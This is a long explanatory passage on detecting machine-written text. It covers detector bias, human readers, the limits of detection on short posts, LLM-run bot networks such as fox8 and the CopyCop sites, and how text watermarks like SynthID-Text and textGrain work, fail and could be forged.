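In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% as machine-written, a figure repeated in *GPTZero AI Detector Review for 2026*. The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language use more common words and simpler sentences. This lowers the perplexity of their text, so a detector that relies on perplexity misclassifies it.

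A trained classifier can avoid this error if its training data include enough human writing of this kind. Pangram's training pool had 165,000 documents by learners of English. Emi and Spero kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of training, and Pangram flagged none of them. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and about five of 5,600 texts (0.09%) by learners at Asian universities. Emi and Spero report that GPTZero's detector, after an update in 2023, flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% if its label "possible AI content" is not counted as a flag.

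These results suggest that the bias is not inevitable, and that the 61.3% figure should not be applied to current commercial detectors. But the results come from detector companies and mostly concern student writing. A detector with a perfect score on 91 essays could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. Dugan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their own results supported the finding of bias and that the problem of false positives remained unsolved. They opposed using detectors to discipline people.

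GPTZero classifies text polished by a model as AI-generated, so fewer false positives would not help someone who has a model correct an article they wrote in their second language.

### Human readers

Most people are poor at detecting machine-written text. In the tests for *MAGE*, human readers recognised 61% of human texts and 48% of machine-written ones, an average of 54.5%, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT had the same average, but it labelled nearly everything human and caught only 12% of the machine-written texts.

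Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that these frequent users did far better. They took 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the New York Times. For each, they had a model write an article of similar length with the same title and subtitle. They paid freelancers to read the articles, decide whether a person or a model had written each one, and explain why. Pangram and GPTZero gave the researchers free access to their detectors, and Russell and Karpinska later worked with Pangram staff on the newspaper audit.

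Four of the readers did not use language models for writing. In the first round, which had 60 articles, they caught 57% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited machine-written text daily, made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. The researchers did not train any of the five, and none of them learned which answers were wrong.

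This table shows the share of machine-written articles caught in the three rounds with undisguised text:

| Model | Majority vote of the five | Individual readers | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 100% | 97% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 17–100% | 100% | 77% |

The majority vote also classified every article correctly in two rounds with disguised text. Its only mistake across all 300 articles was missing an AI-generated one. GPTZero's *AI Detection* objects that the researchers tested a January 2025 version of the detector without identifying the version in the paper, and that comparisons mean little without that information.

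Voting did much of the work. On average, each of the five caught 87% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least three of them would catch a machine-written article is

0.87⁵ + 5 × 0.87⁴ × 0.13 + 10 × 0.87³ × 0.13² = 0.98

By the same calculation, the false positive rate falls from 5.6% to about 0.2%. If 5% of texts were machine-generated, more than half of a typical single reader's flags would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the group's.

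### What the readers noticed

The five readers' errors may have been independent because they looked for different things. They mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three items. The experienced readers also knew that small grammatical mistakes suggest a human writer. The inexperienced ones tended to believe the opposite, and they took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine.

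Some of the clues were specific to journalism. One reader noticed when every quoted source spoke in the same formal voice as the article. Another noticed the names of the people in the stories. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Human reporters tended to repeat "says", while the models more often used alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

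The same clues caused errors. When the readers wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, often because a reporter had used a word like "crucial". Giving a chatbot written instructions based on the readers' advice did not reproduce their skill. With these instructions, GPT-4o caught 78% of the machine-written articles at best and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones.

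Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a five-reader vote cost $10. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram cost about two cents per passage on average. A panel of readers could check a disputed opinion piece before publication, but not a platform's daily posts. Readers can also explain their decision, which would help an editor who has to raise the matter with a contributor.

All the models in the experiment date from 2024, so the result may not hold for those of late 2026. Some of the readers' knowledge was already specific to particular models. One reader, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same round. Another, who had learned to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's when that model began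 to write more informally.

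## From short posts to accounts and campaigns

Most of the tests so far used articles and essays, but many social media posts are only a sentence long. Investigators can make up for the lack of text by judging many posts from one account together, or by comparing accounts and websites that may have the same operator.

### Why a single post is hard to judge

Disaster reports are an extreme case. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) took 3,000 real posts about nine disasters. They had a language model lightly proofread each one, and had a model write a new post reporting the same facts. In 7% of cases, the new post and the proofread human one were identical. There are few ways to report how many people an earthquake killed and where, and if a person and a model write the same sentence, no detector can tell from the text which of them wrote it.

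Detectors classify posts more accurately when the posts are even slightly longer. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested detectors on posts in which language models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.62 on posts of up to 50 characters and 0.78 on posts of more than 150 characters. For a classifier trained on such imitations, the AUC rose from 0.92 on the shorter posts to 0.99 on the longer ones.

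### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved that how well any detector can do is limited by how much human and machine writing differ, measured by the total variation distance, or TV. The TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the share of machine-written texts and the share of human texts that fall in the set. If the set with the largest difference contains 50% of a model's posts and 30% of people's posts, the TV is 0.2. A TV of 0 means that people and the model produce every text equally often, and a TV of 1 means that they never produce the same text.

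The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the highest rates that this rule allows (never more than 1) gives the limit:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written posts is 0.2, the highest possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector could catch at most 21% of the machine-written posts. If 5% of all posts were machine-written, nearly half of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

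Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance between human and machine text to shrink as models get better at imitating people. The theorem doesn't give a value for this distance, which is hard to estimate for real writing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but consider it too pessimistic for many practical cases, because investigators often have more than one text. Their example is a Twitter account with many posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between whole collections of n posts is approximately

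TV for n posts ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

where C, the Chernoff information, measures how much the two sources differ in a single post. However small C is, the TV approaches 1 as n grows, provided C is not exactly zero. The price of better imitation is therefore a larger sample. By Chakraborty and colleagues' estimate, the number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV of a single post quadruples it.

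Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of people's. One post containing it is weak evidence that a model wrote the post. But if we have 100 posts from each account and flag every account that uses the phrase in more than half of them, we catch 97% of the machine-run accounts and wrongly flag about 2% of the human ones. Long articles are easier to classify than short posts for the same reason.

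### Tests on social media posts

The *TweepFake* collection by Fagni and colleagues was an early test of detection on tweets, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It contains only English tweets, and its bots used GPT-2 and older techniques such as Markov chains, which choose each word based only on the previous few.

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test, with 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. People wrote about 58,000 of the texts, and seven language models produced the rest by rewording them. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.72 and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.74. Classifiers trained on part of the collection reached 0.95 to 0.98 on the rest.

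In this test, Discord messages were the easiest to classify and Gab posts were the hardest. Length did not explain the differences between platforms, since half of the Discord messages had nine words or fewer. Macko and colleagues speculate that the amount of abuse on Gab makes its posts harder to classify. The platform used for training also mattered. On Twitter posts, classifiers trained on Twitter had an average AUC of 0.98, those trained on Telegram 0.95 and those trained on Discord 0.82.

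In a June 2026 paper, Trokhymovych and colleagues argue that rewording existing posts is a poor way to simulate a bot. They paired 73,521 real posts by 6,326 users, in 17 languages, with imitations of the same users that two models wrote for the same discussions. Zero-shot detectors had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68 on single posts, and a classifier trained on *MultiSocial* had 0.70. Classifiers trained on the new collection reached up to 0.97, but only 0.73 in Chinese. The larger model's posts were harder to detect.

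The formula for the limit also gives the minimum TV needed to reach a given AUC. An AUC of 0.97 requires a TV of at least 0.75, so the human and machine-written posts in this collection differed a great deal. The best possible detector could match Fast-DetectGPT's AUC of 0.68 with a TV of 0.2. The zero-shot detectors were therefore missing most of the available evidence, and their low scores don't show that these posts were inherently undetectable.

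The same kinds of detector were no better than guessing on the disaster posts in *CrisisFake*, from September 2026. The posts averaged about 13 to 17 words. Zhou and Zhan tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and direct questions to chatbots, using several underlying models for each, and the 14 combinations had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52. They then set thresholds on posts about other disasters, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%. The best combination caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones, so a flag made it more likely that a person had written the post.

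They also retrained the final step of a detector made for social media, which raised its AUC from 0.52 to 0.82. But much of this improvement came from shortcuts. When they compared only the original human posts with the plain factual machine-written ones, the retrained detector had an AUC of 0.73, while a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as the length of the post and whether it had a hashtag, had 0.78. One of these features was a stray "RT" (for "retweet") that Zhou and Zhan's data cleaning had accidentally left in 10.8% of the machine-written posts and practically none of the human ones. After they removed most of these cues from all the posts, the retrained detector's AUC fell to 0.59.

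All the machine-written posts in *CrisisFake* come from one fairly small model, so posts from other models might be easier or harder to detect. Detection errors would do serious harm in a disaster. During Hurricane Harvey, people posted rescue requests with their addresses on social media. A false request could send a boat to the wrong street, and a detector that wrongly flagged a real request could delay a rescue. Zhou and Zhan advise against using a text detector to decide which disaster posts responders see.

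### From posts to accounts

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform use a language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one group that did by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search found 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase. Of the 100 they checked, 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers, but several of the others kept linking to the same three supposed news sites. They then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The network mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

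Trokhymovych and colleagues used these bots, along with 1,140 human accounts, to test detectors on data that none of them had seen in training. They scored each post, then averaged the scores for each account. These are the AUCs:

| Detector | Posts like those in its training | Real bots, single posts | Real bots, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | (no training) | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on *MultiSocial* | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
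| Sun and colleagues' detector | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classifier trained on imitations of real users | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.989 |

Every trained detector did far worse on the real bots' posts than on posts like those it was trained on. The earlier estimates for Medium, Quora and Reddit come from the detector in the third row, so its result affects them too. The corrected Reddit figure of 1.2% assumed that this detector catches 95% of machine-written posts. If it misses many more of the short ones, the true share was higher.

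Judging whole accounts helped every detector, and the best one became nearly perfect. With just 20 posts per account, its AUC was already about 0.97. We can compare this with what theory predicts. If the scores of bots and people follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC depends only on d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a d of 0.82. Averaging 20 independent posts divides the random spread by √20, or about 4.5, but leaves the distance between the averages unchanged, so d rises to 3.7 and the AUC to 0.995.

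The real figure was lower, probably because posts from one account resemble each other. A person who always writes smooth, formal sentences will get high scores on post after post, and averaging can't remove that. If the scores within an account have a correlation of ρ, then n posts provide only as much evidence as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.05 would reduce 20 posts to the equivalent of about 10, for an AUC of 0.97. It would also explain why the longer histories, which run to as many as 200 tweets, helped so little more. Their AUC of 0.989 is what about 15 independent posts would give. There may be other reasons for the gap, since the scores may not follow normal distributions and Yang and Menczer can't guarantee that ChatGPT wrote all of the bots' posts.

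An AUC of 0.989 is still too low for banning accounts automatically. If we again assume normal distributions, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people would catch 82% of the bots. If 1% of a platform's accounts were bots, 55% of the flagged accounts would belong to people. Trokhymovych and colleagues want a human to review each case before a platform acts.

The test was also easier than detecting bots on a platform today. The fox8 bots date from 2023 and were run so carelessly that they posted ChatGPT's refusals, as Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge. The human accounts' posts are years older than ChatGPT, so none of these people could have used it to polish their writing, as many people on platforms now do.

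### Timing, profiles and networks

Yang and Menczer's attempt to find more bots shows how badly a text detector can perform in practice. They averaged the scores that OpenAI's 2023 classifier gave each account's posts and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 bots from the human accounts, which gave a respectable F1 score of 0.84. When they applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had just one or two very short posts, and both "thank you" and "amen" scored well above the threshold.

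The accounts' behaviour towards each other had exposed the fox8 network. On average, each bot followed 13 of the others. Most followed a similar number, whereas follower counts in natural networks vary widely. The bots also replied to each other about 12 times as often as accounts did in a comparison group of people interested in AI. The three websites they promoted shared an internet address, and their domains had been registered within two days of each other.

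Examining the bots one at a time would not have revealed most of this. Botometer, a widely used bot detector, uses over 1,000 features of an account, including its profile, posts and connections, but it detected almost none of the fox8 bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT's release, and each account looked fairly normal. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so their age did not make them suspicious either.

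A search for coordination compares accounts with each other instead. It usually has three steps:

1. For each account, list the links it shares, the posts it retweets and the times at which it posts.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. Two accounts that repeatedly share the same obscure link within seconds of each other get a high score.
3. Group the accounts with high scores and have a person examine each group.

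Accounts can be similar for innocent reasons. Fans of a band share the same links, and many will post within minutes of a new song. Investigators therefore need a comparison group with similar interests, like the one Yang and Menczer used. According to their review of earlier work, these methods can be very precise for one campaign but often fail on another, because the accounts in each campaign resemble each other in different ways.

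Such evidence is valuable because it is largely independent of writing style. In the example above, 55% of flagged accounts belonged to people. Suppose that half of all bots but only 0.5% of people also repeatedly share obscure links with other suspicious accounts. If this behaviour is unrelated to how they write, only about 1% of the accounts that meet both conditions belong to people. However, requiring both conditions catches only 41% of the bots.

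Platforms are in the best position to examine accounts and campaigns, because they have the posting times and connections of every account. Outside researchers have lost much of their access. Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that their study might become impossible to repeat. This is one reason Trokhymovych and colleagues worked on detectors that need only text.

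### The CopyCop websites

Investigators can also compare the articles on a network of websites. CopyCop is a network of news-style sites that spreads the stories of Storm-1516, the pro-Russian operation described earlier. Some of its French sites impersonated real outlets such as Le Monde and Ouest-France. VIGINUM, France's monitor of foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the security company Recorded Future's research arm, exposed the French sites in 2025.

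In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (August 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the Ouest-France press group, covering the same 12 months. The CopyCop sites were already going offline as the researchers collected the articles, so the 84 are the ones they could still reach.

The most direct evidence of machine writing was text that the operators had evidently not meant to publish. Icard and colleagues found traces of instructions to a language model on 50 of the 84 sites. One article included a ten-point checklist from the model marking its instructions as completed, among them to condemn President Macron, write positively about Putin and remove references to other media. A human reporter is unlikely to have written such a checklist.

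Other traces are weaker evidence. In all, 238 articles, or 9%, contained some kind of leak:

| Type of leak | Articles |
|---|---|
| Comments on the instructions or the source article | 115 |
| Claims to be an expert, as the instructions had requested | 81 |
| Stray English in a French article | 42 |

Most of the 81 articles with claims of expertise came from a single site. Some of the stray English, such as an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from a website template. Icard and colleagues used another language model to find the leaks and did not have people check the results, so they treat the counts as approximate. An article without a leak could still be machine-written. Yang and Menczer predicted in 2023 that bots would stop exposing themselves in this way, but at least one major operation was still making the same mistake two years later.

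Excluding exact duplicates, nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the Ouest-France articles. A reader who saw only one of these articles could not have noticed the repetition.

On average, 11% of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the mainstream press. In an article of typical length, that is one or two sentences instead of about six. The difference fits the instruction to remove references to other media, but scarce quotation is not a general sign of machine writing. Many flagged articles in American newspapers had long quotations that seemed genuine. Propaganda may also be poorly sourced in general. Icard and colleagues cite an earlier study of a different set of propaganda articles, in which only 35% had adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream articles.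 The two French collections differ in purpose as well as authorship, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the model from that of the propagandist.

The attempt to identify the model was much less conclusive. Insikt Group had attributed the articles to Meta's Llama 3 family and named three likely versions. Icard and colleagues tested this with RAIDAR, which relies on models' tendency to change machine-written text less than human writing when they rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite both collections:

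| Rewriting model | Suspected by Insikt Group? | Which articles did it change less? |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of Llama 3 | Yes | CopyCop |
| Mistral | No | CopyCop (largest difference) |
| Zephyr, based on Mistral | No | CopyCop |
| Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma | No | Ouest-France |

All three suspected models gave the predicted result, but so did two that nobody had suspected, and Mistral fitted best. Icard and colleagues conclude that the test supports the attribution to Llama 3 but suggests that Mistral models may also have been involved. Even this conclusion may be too definite, because the differences were small and the test can't identify a model that was not among the seven. Llama 3 is plausible, but this test supports it no more than it supports Mistral.

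Knowing the model for certain would still not identify the operator, because anyone can use open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral. The link to Storm-1516 comes from the investigations by VIGINUM and Insikt Group, which Icard and colleagues took as their starting point.

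## Watermarks in generated text

Icard and colleagues had to guess from small differences which model wrote the CopyCop articles. A watermark can make that question much easier to answer. Google and Anthropic watermark the text that their Gemini and Claude models generate, and OpenAI is starting to do the same for ChatGPT. But few outsiders can test for these watermarks, and people who run an open-weight model themselves don't have to watermark its output.

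### The favoured list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme that adds a few steps each time the model produces a token:

1. The model scores every possible next token, as usual.
2. A program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator. The same token and key always produce the same numbers.
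3. The program uses these numbers to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured list.
4. It adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the score of every favoured token, then converts all the scores into probabilities.
5. It draws the next token according to these probabilities.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its probability by e^δ, before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. Suppose papaya and durian are on the favoured list when the model names a tropical fruit:

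| Fruit | On the favoured list? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | No | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Papaya | Yes | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Lychee | No | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Durian | Yes | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The chance that the model picks a favoured fruit rises from 35% to 80%. A reader wouldn't notice a preference for papaya, because the favoured list changes with the preceding token and will include mango elsewhere.

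To test a text, a program with the key recreates the lists and counts the favoured tokens. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of favoured ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list. Someone writing without the key would use about γT favoured tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how many standard deviations the text is above what chance would produce.

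When γ = 0.5, an article of 200 tokens with 140 favoured ones has a z-score of (140 − 100) / √50 = 5.7. A post of 30 tokens with 21 favoured ones has a z-score of (21 − 15) / √7.5 = 2.2. The favoured share is 70% in both, but only the article exceeds the usual threshold of 4. About one in 50 human-written posts of 30 tokens would contain at least 21 favoured tokens by chance. At a share of 70%, a text needs just over 100 tokens to exceed the threshold.

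With a threshold of 4, the false positive rate is about 0.003%, or roughly 30 wrong flags per million human-written texts. This rate follows from the random choice of lists, so nobody has to estimate it from samples of human writing, as they do with other detectors. For the same reason, a plain style or a small vocabulary doesn't make a writer more likely to be flagged. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 20 times gains 20 favoured tokens from one random choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

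The test doesn't need the prompt or even a language model, so an unusual subject, such as the capybara astrophysicist, can't cause the errors it causes in a perplexity detector.

### Why predictable wording is hard to mark

A watermark works only where the model has a real choice. Suppose "Berlin" has a probability of 0.999 after "The capital of Germany is" and is on the unfavoured list. Even if every other token is favoured, a δ of 2 lowers its probability only to 0.993. The model will almost certainly still write "Berlin", so the word provides no evidence of the watermark. The same is true of a football score or a quotation, which the model has to reproduce exactly.

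Suppose names, scores and quotations fix 120 tokens of a 200-token match report. About 60 of these will be favoured by chance. If the model picks favoured tokens for 80% of the other 80, that adds 64, for a total of 124 and a z of 3.4, which is too low for the test to flag the report. With only 40 fixed tokens, the total would be 148 and z would be 6.8. The arithmetic is the same if a reporter wrote the 120 tokens and a model added the rest.

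Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 200-token texts that a small language model wrote as continuations of news-style passages. The detection test caught 98.4% of them, including all 375 with the least predictable wording. The texts it missed were typically near-verbatim copies of human text the model had memorised.

### SynthID-Text

The favoured list changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing slightly less natural. At OpenAI in 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme that avoids this by keeping the probabilities and replacing only the random numbers that decide each draw. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this approach to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi could later recognise where they came from.

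Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, follows the same principle. It chooses each token by holding a tournament. A single round works like this:

1. The program draws two candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities. Both can be the same token.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss.
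3. The candidate with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, the program picks one at random.

The full version starts with more candidates and plays several rounds, with new scores in each. More rounds make the mark stronger.

With the four fruits, the two candidates differ 65.5% of the time. When they do, there is a 75% chance that at least one has a score of 1, in which case the winner does too. When they are the same, the chance is 50%. Overall, the winner has a score of 1 about 66% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. For "Berlin", with its probability of 0.999, the figure is 50.05%, so predictable words are as hard to mark with this method as with the favoured list. The test recalculates the scores for a whole text and averages them.

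Mango still wins the tournament half the time on average, because the scores are random and, before anyone knows them, each candidate is equally likely to win.

Google tested whether its SynthID-Text watermark affects quality by serving watermarked text to some Gemini users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. Across nearly 20 million responses, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, note that Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. They tested SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and also found no meaningful loss of quality in prose. On 500 questions, the watermark changed the answers' average perplexity by 0.3%, no more than the change that rerunning the model with different random numbers might produce.

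### How often the tests find a mark

Ratings from Gemini users cannot show how well the test works. Three other experiments give detection rates:

| Watermark | False positive rate | Caught at 200 tokens | Caught at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 0.003% | 98.4% | Not reported |
| SynthID-Text on two open-weight models (Nemecek and colleagues) | 1% | 39% | 56–59% |
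| textGrain, OpenAI's watermark (OpenAI's own test) | 1% | About 80% | About 95% |

The textGrain figures come from Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and are for passages about psychology. OpenAI reported much lower rates for mathematics. It also said textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

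The table is not a fair comparison, because the models and texts differ. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores, and Google's trained detector might have caught more. The favoured list also had an easier task because it ran on an older model without chatbot tuning. Such tuning tends to make wording more uniform and probably leaves less room for a mark.

Even a 200-token text, about 150 words, is longer than most social media posts. A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for scanning a whole platform. If 0.5% of its posts carried OpenAI's watermark and the test caught 80% of them, 71% of the flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives, but the test would then miss more short texts.

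OpenAI's design also gives up some detectability. In Aaronson's scheme, the key completely determines each token, so a model tends to give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. textGrain limits the key's influence and leaves some ordinary randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out what this costs when people have edited a text or mixed it with their own writing. In a text of n tokens, let n^(−p) be the share of tokens that still carry the mark, and n^(−q) the probability that the model departs from its most likely token. For very long texts, detection is possible only if

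p + q < 1/2 for the basic version of textGrain, or 2p + q < 1 for Aaronson's scheme

For a 10,000-token text in which the model departs from its first choice 10% of the time (q = 0.25), the mark must survive in roughly 10% of the tokens with textGrain, but only about 3% with Aaronson's scheme. These figures are approximate because the theorem ignores constant factors.

### Who marks text and who can test for it

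By late 2026, three of the largest AI companies had deployed text watermarks or begun to:

| Company | Text it marks | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Output from Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | Output from Claude models launched since August 2026 and many older ones, worldwide | Eligible regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and universities, and EU civil society groups, plus some business customers |
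| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, under a plan announced on 5 October 2026; elsewhere, only for customers who build on its models and switch the mark on | Researchers and expert organisations that it approves |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that support watermarking. For six of the older ones, the mark may be missing under some settings. OpenAI said its rollout in the EU would take several weeks. On 6 November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) still could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

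All three companies have signed a voluntary EU code on marking AI-generated content, as have Meta, Microsoft and about 185 other organisations. But the code accepts other techniques, so a company can sign it without watermarking its text.

An ordinary reader can't check a suspicious article for any of these marks. Stellman (2026) makes this point about Claude in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* and notes that AI companies keep their detectors and keys under tight control. Keeping the key secret makes a watermark harder to avoid or fake, but restricted access limits its value. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, says that Google's restrictions made its mark of little use to academics who wanted to know whether their students were using AI, and that he mostly sends them to Pangram instead.

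A newsroom with access would still have to run a separate test for each company, because each company uses its own key and there is no shared test. Each additional test would also add errors. Three tests with a false positive rate of 1% each would together flag about 3% of human-written articles.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text years earlier. Aaronson designed his scheme there in the autumn of 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. According to Aaronson, the company's leaders decided against using it mainly because they feared that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't mark its text. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over releasing it. Some users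 had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. A spokesperson quoted by BTW Media said that bad actors could circumvent the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. Nemecek and colleagues add that OpenAI was concerned about how many people a widely used test would wrongly flag, even with a low error rate.

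Unlike some older detectors, a watermark test doesn't mistake simple English for machine writing. But if people have a chatbot translate or rewrite their work, the result would carry the chatbot's watermark, and others might treat the work as fake.

The commercial objection is strongest when only one company marks its text. The EU's duty to mark generated content weakens this objection, because competitors that serve the same market have to comply too. OpenAI has now changed its position, but only partly. It told users that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", and customers who build on its models can leave the mark off. Its fear of losing customers had some basis. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports that people cancelled their Claude subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark, but they don't say how many.

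### What a mark proves

A mark is evidence that a company's model chose many of the words in a text. It can't show whose ideas the words express or whether those ideas are true. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. If a reporter asks Claude to correct only an article's grammar and punctuation, Claude may make too few changes to detect. If the reporter asks for a translation, Claude chooses every word and the whole article carries the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could mark their own press releases in this way. A newspaper that treated all marked texts as deepfakes would be wrong about many of them.

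The absence of a mark proves even less, because the text may be human-written, too short or too predictable to test, or written by a model that doesn't mark its output. Heavy rewriting also weakens a mark. Rijo reports that the detection rate for OpenAI's watermark fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking. The program that draws the tokens also adds the watermark, so anyone who runs a model on their own computers can leave that step out. The evidence on the CopyCop websites suggested that their text came from Llama or Mistral, which are both open-weight. If that is right, a rule requiring watermarks in text from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have exposed them.

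A watermark could also reveal who used the model, which would matter to a source who had a chatbot reword a leaked document to disguise their style. Anthropic says its mark contains no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could still trace users by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matches a text. Outsiders cannot rule this out without an audit.

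### Forged marks

A watermark test can show that a text contains too many favoured tokens to be a coincidence, but not how they got there. The false positive rate of 0.003% accounts only for texts that pass by chance. Someone who obtained the key, or learned enough about the lists of favoured tokens, could produce a text that passes the test even though the company's model didn't generate it.

Suppose an official wants to discredit a leaked letter from a whistleblower. The official's allies could circulate a slightly reworded copy with a forged watermark and claim that a chatbot wrote the letter. With a z-score of 5.7, their evidence would look far stronger than a score from an ordinary detector. The whistleblower could respond with the unmarked original, but would have to prove that it came first. The whistleblower would also depend on the company that holds the watermark key, because only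 that company could investigate the forgery.

With some watermarks, anyone can check for the mark using a public key, but only the holder of a separate private key can add it. Companies could use this scheme to let the public test text for their watermarks without making forgery easier. It would not protect people whose genuine writing a chatbot had translated or reworded, because that text would carry an authentic mark.

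### The case for marking anyway

Aaronson accepts that people can remove watermarks with a little extra work, but he endorses the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that watermarking does more good than harm. Defenders argue that most people who pass off a chatbot's answer as their own use a popular service and don't try to disguise it, so watermarking by the main providers would still identify most casual use. Even professional propagandists can be careless. The operators of DC Weekly published a notice that GPT-3 had written an article, and the fox8 bots posted ChatGPT's refusals.

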